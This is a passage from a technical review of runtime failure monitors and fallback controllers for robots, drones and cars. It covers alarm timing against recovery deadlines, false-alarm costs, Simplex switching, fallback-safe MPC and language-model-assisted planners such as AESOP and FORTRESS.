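A hard push produces a stronger signal than a gentle one but leaves less time to act. Liu and colleagues measured both effects, after training the monitor only on light and medium disturbances:

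| Disturbance | Timely recall | Share recoverable | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 71.2% | 90.4% | 50.1% |
| Medium | 78.3% | 74.2% | 47.8% |
| Heavy | 82.0% | 42.1% | 34.2% |

As disturbances got stronger, timely recall rose, but the share of recoverable runs fell by more than half. A benchmark that measured only detection would make the strongest disturbances look easiest to handle.

Timely recall and recoverability must be percentages of different sets of runs, because an alarm cannot come in time in 82.0% of runs if only 42.1% of them have a last useful moment. If timely recall covers only the recoverable runs, multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all runs with a useful alarm, which is 64% for light disturbances and 35% for heavy ones.

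Two timing problems caused more than half of the remaining failures. Liu and colleagues gave 140 of them to annotators who did not know what the research team expected in each case. In 31.4%, the alarm was missing or too late. In another 23.6%, recovery had become physically impossible before the new plan could start. Most of the others came from unclear camera views or from a policy that could not produce a working plan even with enough time.

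Artificial disturbances may be easier to detect than ordinary mistakes because they start abruptly. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested the monitor on 186 failures that arose without interference. Timely recall was 70.4%, somewhat lower than for the disturbed runs. People judged the last recoverable moment for these failures from recordings, so this figure is less reliable than one based on replays.

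### Carrying on or backing away

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared two responses, letting the policy continue or running a script that releases any held object and backs the arm away. They saved the simulation every eight steps and tried each response at least four times from each checkpoint, or 16 times when the result was close. Checkpoints with close results needed about 10 successes in 16 tries to count as recoverable.

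These repeated tries need some randomness, because a policy that always makes the same choice repeats its failure. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues added small random errors to the arm's movements. When they removed the errors, carrying on never succeeded in any of the 61 failures they could replay exactly, but the script could still recover from at least one checkpoint in 31 of them.

With the random errors, adding the script raised the number of failed runs with a recoverable checkpoint from 14 to 34 out of 66. In runs of up to 220 steps, the median last recoverable checkpoint was step 44 when the policy carried on and step 64 with the script. In the 13 runs that were recoverable with or without the script, the last recoverable checkpoint came a median of 40 steps later with the script, although it came earlier in two of them.

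In the other 32 runs, no detector could have helped, however fast. The choice of fallback therefore limits how many failures a monitor can prevent, and in this experiment the limit was about half.

The chance to recover often ended before anything had visibly gone wrong. When the response was to let the policy continue, the last recoverable checkpoint came a median of 7 steps after the first grasp attempt and 34 steps before the arm dropped the object, in the runs where those events occurred. A monitor that raised an alarm 20 steps before the drop would therefore usually be too late for this response.

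### Why an earlier alarm is not always better

For a car approaching an obstacle at constant speed, braking sooner always leaves more room. The scripted recovery does not have this property, because its effect depends on what the arm is doing when it starts. Suppose that an arm is carrying a block across a table with a gap in the middle (an invented example):

| Position of the block | Chance of success if the script releases it |
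|---|---|
| Over the near side of the table | 80% |
| Over the gap | 10% |
| Over the far side of the table | 70% |

An alarm in the middle of the movement is worse than one shortly afterwards. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested 20 failed runs in detail, with 32 tries at every checkpoint. In 8 of the runs, the chance of success under the script fell and then rose again. They found no clear case of this when the policy carried on.

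They therefore define the deadline as the last recoverable checkpoint, without assuming that every earlier one is recoverable. An alarm before the deadline can still come at a moment when an immediate response would fail. A robot that could predict such moments might do better to wait a few steps before responding.

Such gaps could also cause errors in the binary search that Shangguan and colleagues use, which is reliable only if every stop after a failed one also fails. Stopping a fast tray pushes the object forward, so a stop at top speed might throw it off while a later stop, after the arm has slowed for a turn, would not. The search would then return a moment that is too early. The labels would still mark a stop that works, but a monitor trained on them would be more cautious than necessary.

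### Late compared with what?

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared the timing of several monitors' alarms with the last recoverable checkpoint. One monitor measures how long the gripper has gone without noticeable movement. Others detect jerky commands, disagreement between several sampled plans, or warning signs in the policy's internal activations. The comparison was possible only for failures in which the monitor raised an alarm and the run had a recoverable checkpoint. When the policy carried on after the alarm, every monitor was late in more than half of these failures.

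An alarm at a random time would also be late in about 73% of recoverable failures in the runs with the main policy. The deadline usually comes early in the run, so most possible alarm times fall after it. With a deadline at step 44 of 220, for example, a random alarm is late 80% of the time. Monitors based on internal activations were late at a rate within the range expected from random alarms. Lateness therefore has to be compared with this kind of baseline to tell whether a monitor's timing is good or bad.

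The monitor that waits for the gripper to stop moving more clearly raises its alarm too late, because an arm is usually in trouble before it gets stuck. On failed runs, this monitor's average alarm came at step 133, about 70 steps after the median deadline with the script.

When researchers haven't measured the deadline for recovery, they often use the moment the failure becomes visible instead. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to estimate that moment in recordings of failed runs, then compared several monitors. On one policy, FIPER, which combines novelty with uncertainty about actions, had the highest balanced accuracy, at 0.81, but its alarms came an average of 49% of the run's length after the failure became visible. On another policy, Diff-DAgger raised alarms 12% of the run's length before the failure became visible and caught nearly every failure,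 but its balanced accuracy of 0.53 implies that it also flagged about 93% of successful runs.

These results probably understate how often alarms come too late. In the runs that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replayed, the last recoverable checkpoint typically came before the visible drop, so even an alarm at the visible onset might be too late.

### Trading false alarms for timely ones

Rogers and colleagues measured how the alarm threshold affects timing relative to the last useful moment. Their monitor estimates the probability of failure from a policy's internal activations, averaged over 40 steps. It alarms when two estimates in a row exceed the threshold. They tested it on a simulated arm that has up to 520 steps to finish each household task:

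| Alarm threshold | False alarms on successful runs | Failures with an alarm in time | Median time left after those alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 removed most of the false alarms, but it also removed more than half of the timely ones, and those that remained left less time to recover. This tradeoff is much worse than for an ideal detector of a sudden change, where a large reduction in false alarms adds only a short delay. In these tasks, the evidence of failure is weak at first and builds up slowly, as it does for an incipient fault.

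The monitor still did better than chance. If it had flagged runs at random at the start, the share of failures with a timely alarm would have matched the false-alarm rate. Instead, that share was clearly higher at every threshold. But the test included only 35 failures with a measured last useful moment, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### When a false alarm costs more than a failure

Whether a 14% false alarm rate is acceptable depends on what the robot does after an alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked this out for the simplest response, in which the robot stops, someone resets the scene and the robot tries again. They set the penalty for a reset at 1 and the penalty for a typical successful run at 0.1.

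In their main test, 13.7% of runs failed. Each failure lasted for 220 steps, so stopping it at the very first step saves about 0.23. Stopping a successful run by mistake costs about 1.24, because the robot needs a reset and another attempt. Balancing the two gives the highest affordable rate of false alarms:

(0.137/0.863) × 0.23/1.24 ≈ 3%

This is the limit for a perfect detector that catches every failure immediately. The monitor that waits for the gripper to stop moving catches 88% of failures and saves an average of 87 steps per failure caught, which lowers its limit to 1.0%. Its false alarm rate was 7.25%, so using it was worse than leaving the robot alone. The designers had chosen its threshold to give a 5% false alarm rate on earlier data.

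No monitor clearly reduced costs with the two strongest combinations of policy and task. Having alarms trigger the scripted recovery cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, because false alarms no longer required a reset, but the monitors still showed no clear benefit. Monitors can help more when the policy is worse. With a weakened policy that failed in 87 of 150 runs, the maximum benefit from a perfect detector rose to about 10%. With another that failed in 34% of runs, a monitor based on internal activations lowered costs slightly in some tests.

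The calculation depends heavily on the failed runs in this benchmark timing out without breaking anything. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and an immediate alarm prevented it, the tolerable false alarm rate in the main test would rise from about 3% to about 14%. A monitor may therefore be worth using on an arm that drops heavy parts, even if it would waste time on an arm that only fails to place a bowl.

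The time limit also affects which runs count as recoverable. A robot that tries again at step 150 has only 70 steps left, while a typical successful run takes about 100, so it may fail only because it runs out of time. In an additional test with another policy, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues gave each new attempt enough steps for a typical successful run, regardless of the original deadline. The last recoverable checkpoint moved later by a median of 30 steps, and more than half of the 55 failures switched between recoverable and unrecoverable. The test used data from before the team corrected an error in how it reproduced camera noise, so the exact numbers may be off. But for a slow task with no physical point of no return, the designer's deadline can matter as much as the robot's dynamics.

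## Controllers that keep an escape available while the detector decides

If engineers cannot make a detector faster, they can keep the robot further from the edge of its recoverable set. This lengthens the time budget when a fault begins, so the same detection delay does less harm. The car approaching the fallen tree could have gained time by driving more slowly. Some controllers build this reserve into every decision, and others also keep a complete escape plan ready before any alarm.

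### The Simplex switching rule

The Simplex architecture combines an untrusted controller that runs the system in normal operation, a verified fallback controller, and a decision module that switches between them. Musau and colleagues compare it to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and brakes.

The decision module checks the robot's state at regular intervals. If a check finds the robot just inside the recoverable set, waiting for the next check may be too late. The untrusted controller keeps control of the robot until then, and its commands keep acting until the fallback's first command reaches the motors. The module therefore has to switch while at least one decision period plus the response delay remains before the robot could leave the recoverable set.

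Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, calculate this margin from the fastest possible approach to the edge. Let V be the fallback's value function, which is positive inside the recoverable set and zero on its edge. Let r be the fastest rate at which any allowed command can lower V, η the decision period and ρ the response delay. The module switches to the fallback if

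V < r · (η + ρ)

Mehmood and colleagues include only η, because their fallback acts immediately. With both terms, a robot that passes a check has a time budget of at least η + ρ from that moment.

For the car, V is the gap minus the stopping distance, d − v²/(2a). The worst command is to accelerate as hard as the engine allows, at a rate b. Over a time τ = η + ρ, the car then uses up some of the gap, and its stopping distance grows as it speeds up. Adding the two effects gives the margin:

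(1 + b/a) · (vτ + bτ²/2)

With brakes of 6 m/s² and an engine that can accelerate the car at 2 m/s², the results are:

| Decision period plus response delay | Smallest gap allowed at 30 m/s | Highest speed allowed with a 90 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 75 m | 32.9 m/s |
| 0.25 s | 85 m | 30.9 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 95 m | 29.0 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 116 m | 25.6 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 138 m | 22.5 m/s |

A delay of one second lowers the highest allowed speed by 22%, and the lower limit applies even when nothing is wrong. Some of the margin covers acceleration that may never happen. If the policy could only hold the car's speed, a 0.5 s delay would require a gap of 90 m at 30 m/s instead of 95 m.

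The module also needs a rule for handing control back. Mehmood and colleagues wait until V exceeds several times the one-period margin, so that the fallback does not have to take over again immediately.

### Can the check keep up with the car?

A Simplex check that takes too long adds to the delay it is supposed to allow for. Musau and colleagues measured this on one-tenth-scale race cars. Their program predicts every position the car could reach in the next second if it keeps its current command. The program switches to the fallback if any of these positions overlaps an obstacle, a wall or the predicted path of another car.

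The cars make a decision every 50 ms, and the check may use 25 ms of that. The program first covers the possible positions with large boxes, then halves the time step and repeats the calculation as long as time remains. Large boxes can cause an unnecessary switch, but they never leave out a position that the model allows.

On the car's onboard computer, a check took about 10 ms on average, and at most 0.03% of checks exceeded the 25 ms limit. On a laptop running the simulated races, the average was 15 ms and nearly 3% exceeded the limit. The onboard computer was faster partly because the real track was narrow, so the program often found a possible collision early and stopped that round of the calculation.

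The check was therefore fast enough, but this did not always prevent collisions. Musau and colleagues ran simulated one-minute races at up to 1.5 m/s, with 60 races for each controller both with and without Simplex:

| Untrusted controller | Races with a collision, no Simplex | Races with a collision, with Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the centre line | 34 | 0 |
| Neural network steering from camera images | 41 | 12 |
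| Steers towards the widest gap | 6 | 10 |

Simplex helped the first two controllers a great deal, but the third had more collisions with it than without. All ten of those collisions happened at the lowest speed in the races with fewer cars. The fallback was a slow version of the same gap-seeking controller, and nobody had verified that it could avoid every collision. Looking further ahead eliminated the collisions in later tests, but the fallback then drove much more of the time.

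Engineers can also do most of the calculation before the robot starts. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) compute recoverable sets for several fallbacks in advance and combine the relevant ones while a wheeled robot drives. Each decision takes 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst. Sets computed in advance tend to be too small, but Jäger and colleagues reduce this problem by using separate sets for different driving conditions.

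### An escape plan that does not need the camera

A Simplex module has to know where the robot is. If the robot finds its position with a camera and the camera system fails, both the check and the fallback may rely on a false position. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, address this with a form of model predictive control (MPC). An ordinary MPC controller plans a sequence of commands, carries out the first one and then plans again. The fallback-safe version always plans two sequences. For a drone, it works like this:

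1. The camera system estimates the drone's position. The planner assumes that the error is within a fixed bound, such as 5 cm in each direction.
2. The planner computes a normal sequence of commands that continues the task.
3. It also computes a fallback sequence that uses only measurements the camera cannot corrupt, such as tilt and speed. For every position error within the bound and every gust up to a set strength, this sequence must avoid failure and end in a safe condition, such as being landed in a field.
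4. Both sequences must start with the same command, and the drone carries it out.
5. If there is no alarm at the next step, the planner starts again. If there is an alarm, the drone ignores the new position estimate and follows the rest of the stored fallback sequence.

The shared first command prevents the drone from making a normal move that would leave it without an escape. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. It kept a landing available on the near side, slowed down, and crossed only once it could plan a landing on the far side. Another drone that looked for an escape only after its vision had failed came down on the road.

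The method guarantees that the robot stays within its safety limits if the planner's model of the robot is correct, disturbances stay within known limits, and the measurements used by the fallback are exact. The guarantee also requires that a fallback plan exists at the start, that the robot can remain in the final safe condition without its camera, and that the position error stays within the bound at every step before the alarm.

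The last assumption limits the detection delay by requiring the alarm to come no later than the first step at which the error exceeds the bound. If a fault develops slowly, the detector has more time before that happens. A wider bound would also give it more time, but the planner would then have to leave room for larger errors throughout the flight. In a simulation of an aircraft driving along a runway, heavy rain degraded the position estimates almost immediately, so there was little time to gain.

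If the alarm comes even one step late, the planner has already replaced the good fallback plan with one based on a false position. In the drone simulations, a vision failure could put the estimated position several metres from the true one, so a plan to land in a field could end on the road. The drone might still survive, but the guarantee no longer applies. The tests did not cover this case, because their monitor detected every failure immediately.

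For a realistic detector, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone set the alarm threshold from recorded runs in which perception failed. They use the novelty score at the first step where the error exceeds the bound. The probability that a new run stays safe is then at least

1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − s

where δ is a risk level the designer chooses, n is the number of recorded failures, and s measures how much new failures differ from the recorded ones. Unlike a threshold based only on successful runs, this one limits missed and late alarms. It needs at least 20 recorded failures to keep the risk below 5%, and even then only if s is zero.

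The runway simulation tested the whole system. A neural network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. The researchers calibrated the monitor on 100 runs in varied weather and tested it on 900 more. With the risk limit set at 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the fallback interrupted would otherwise have failed.

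### Flying on while a language model thinks

After a novelty alarm, a robot still has to decide how to respond. A delivery drone that detects an unfamiliar object near its landing site may need to divert, or may be able to ignore it. Large language models can often make this judgement, but they may take seconds to answer. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system that keeps several escapes available while the robot waits for the model's answer.

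AESOP's fast detector converts a description of the scene into a list of numbers, compares it with lists from earlier flights, and raises an alarm if none is similar enough. Describing the scene and converting the description together take about 0.05 s on the drone's computer. The alarm starts a larger language model, which selects either continuing the flight or one of the escapes.

The planner prepares a route to each of several safe regions, such as a car park and an open field. All the routes are identical for the first K time steps, where K covers the longest expected wait for an answer. After an alarm, the drone follows this shared part, so it can still take any of the routes when the answer arrives. The drone usually slows down during the shared part, because at high speed it would soon be unable to reach every region.

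Sinha and colleagues tested AESOP on 500 simulated flights, assuming that the language model takes up to 1.5 s:

| Planner | Flights that reached the chosen safe region |
|---|---|
| Looks for an escape only after the language model answers | 15% |
| Fallback-safe MPC | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

Fallback-safe MPC does little better than having no plan in advance, because its routes share only their first 0.1 s step. After 1.5 s, the region the language model picks may be out of reach.

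The language models that Sinha and colleagues timed took longer than the assumed delay. GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 s on average to reason through a scene, and GPT-4 took 18.9 s. At its average speed of 2.5 m/s, the simulated drone would fly about 8 m and 47 m in those times. The simulated planner planned only 4 s ahead, so it could not have kept its escapes available until GPT-4 finished.

A faster answer may be less accurate. In text-based tests with an imaginary air taxi, GPT-4 judged 90% of unfamiliar situations correctly when it reasoned step by step, compared with 79% when it answered at once. Even with reasoning, it dismissed 11% of the dangerous situations. AESOP's guarantee covers reaching the region the language model selects, but the model may select the wrong one.

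### Asking the slow questions in advance

FORTRESS, a later system from the same research group, moves the slow reasoning to before the alarm. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, use a vision-language model to find possible landing places during normal flight. Another model lists general hazards, such as people nearby or high temperatures. When the alarm goes off, a smaller model checks whether the objects near each possible path resemble any of these hazards. The times on a real drone were:

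| Task | When it runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Find landing places | Before the alarm | 5.8 s |
| List hazards | Before the alarm | 3.7 to 15.7 s, depending on the model |
| Set the hazard thresholds | Before the alarm | 3.9 to 5.4 s, depending on the model |
| Check for hazards | After the alarm | 0.011 s |
| Plan a path | After the alarm | 1.28 s |

FORTRESS takes about 1.3 s to respond, mostly for path planning. This is less than half of GPT-3.5 Turbo's delay, but a drone flying at 2.5 m/s still covers about 3 m in that time. AESOP has its routes ready before the alarm, whereas FORTRESS stores only destinations and hazards and does not guarantee that a safe path will still exist when planning finishes. FORTRESS could cover this delay by also storing a shared route like AESOP's.

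In a simulated city, FORTRESS found a safe path to a rooftop in more than 90% of cases. It failed when every roof had something dangerous on it. Ganai and colleagues gave AESOP's path planner the same landing places. The planner avoided collisions but could not recognise other hazards, so some of its paths passed close to a fire engine or a rooftop party. The comparison tests path quality, not how well either system handles delay.

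### Giving up the task before control runs out

AESOP and FORTRESS change what the robot is doing only after an alarm. *RAYA* (Mahajan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a controller for small drones and cars, adjusts every command according to how much room for recovery is left. It uses a neural network trained to predict the robot's smallest safety margin over the next stretch of movement. For a drone, the network uses measurements such as height, tilt and remaining motor power.

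The planner then looks for commands that keep this predicted margin above a threshold. As the margin shrinks, another learned component gives less weight to following the planned path and more to staying upright. The drone may drift off course, but it keeps more of its motor power for recovery.

Mahajan and colleagues tested RAYA on a 35 g drone flying six figures of eight in the wind from two fans. In half the flights the drone carried a 3 g attachment, and in the other half one motor received commands 40% weaker than intended. The controllers had no information about either change. Each flew five times in each condition:

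| Controller | Average laps with attachment | Average laps with weak motor | Longest computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MPC | 0.6 | 1.3 | 30 ms |
| MPC with a conventional safety constraint | 1.2 | 3.7 | 34 ms |
| MPC, then correction using the learned margin | 2.1 | 2.0 | 43 ms |
| RAYA | 6.0 | 6.0 | 45 ms |

RAYA completed all ten missions, although the drone touched the floor during one of them, and the other controllers completed none. RAYA was the slowest to compute, so its success did not come from faster computation. The third controller used the same learned margin but corrected each command only after the planner had chosen it. In 93% of its attempts with the attachment and 98% with the weak motor, the motors could no longer deliver the correction it needed.

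In one simulated flight, the learned margin first signalled a problem at 0.75 s, and the late correction first became impossible at 0.85 s. The drone did not crash until 5.45 s.

The advantage was much smaller in simulation. Across 4,200 drone flights, many in very strong wind, RAYA survived 41% and ordinary MPC 34%. For a small car on slippery patches, the figures were 49% and 36%. RAYA's predicted margin comes from training data, so the method, unlike fallback-safe MPC, offers no proof that the robot can recover.

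### When the stored escape is wrong

These designs depend less on a fast detector but more on an accurate model. Fallback-safe MPC can guarantee a landing after the camera fails, but the landing plan assumes that all the rotors work. If a rotor stops, the stored commands may flip the drone. Similarly, a Simplex margin calculated for good brakes is too small for a car with leaking brake lines.

RAYA's flights show that a drone can survive a fault its planner doesn't model. The planner assumed a healthy motor, but it measured the drone's state and replanned 20 times a second, so it could respond to the effects of the weak motor. Passive fault-tolerant drone control also corrects for lost thrust without identifying the fault. But neither approach can restore braking force or thrust that the machine has lost.

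The other reply is to plan for a weaker machine than the one the engineers built. Suppose that the car can see 90 m ahead, has a total delay of 0.5 s and holds its speed until the brakes act. Its highest safe speed depends on how much brake damage the designers want to allow for:

| Weakest brakes allowed for | Highest safe speed | Extra travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² (no damage) | 30.0 m/s | 0% |
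| 5 m/s² | 27.6 m/s | 9% |
| 3 m/s² | 21.8 m/s | 38% |

The car has to drive at the lower speed on every trip, because the margin must already be there when the brakes fail. No speed above zero protects against a complete loss of braking, so the designers still have to choose which faults to cover.

Musau and colleagues measured a similar cost on their simulated race cars. They let the values in the car's model vary by a set percentage, and the program had to allow for every combination. As the range grew, the neural network could drive for less of the time before the fallback took over:

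| Error allowed in the model | Time under the neural network, exact position known | Time under the neural network, position estimated from sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 77% |
| 10% | 80% | 73% |
| 20% | 63% | 58% |
| 30% | 45% | 42% |
| 40% | 37% | 18% |
| 45% | 38% | 2% |

Allowing for an error of up to 10% had little effect. With a 45% error and a realistic position estimate, the fallback controller drove almost all the time, so the neural network was of little use.

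### Slowing down only after an alarm

A robot can avoid much of this permanent loss of speed by slowing down only when something looks unfamiliar, as AESOP does. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s when its novelty detector raises an alarm and a language model takes 3.1 s to decide whether the car should stop. If the car holds its speed during the wait and then brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 168 m to stop. If it brakes at 3 m/s² during the wait and then at 6 m/s², it needs 114 m.

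If the alarm is false, the car can accelerate back to 30 m/s at 2 m/s², having lost about 1.2 s. With an 18.9 s wait, gentle braking would stop the car after 150 m, before the answer arrived. With either delay, the car would have to brake hard for the fallen tree at 90 m without waiting for an answer.

False alarms can add up even when each one causes only a short delay. In the text-based tests of AESOP's fast detector, Sinha and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5% of ordinary scenes would trigger it. At that setting, a drone making 20 checks a second would average one false alarm a second. The alarms would come in clusters because successive camera images look alike, but a drone that slowed for several seconds each time could still spend much of its flight waiting.
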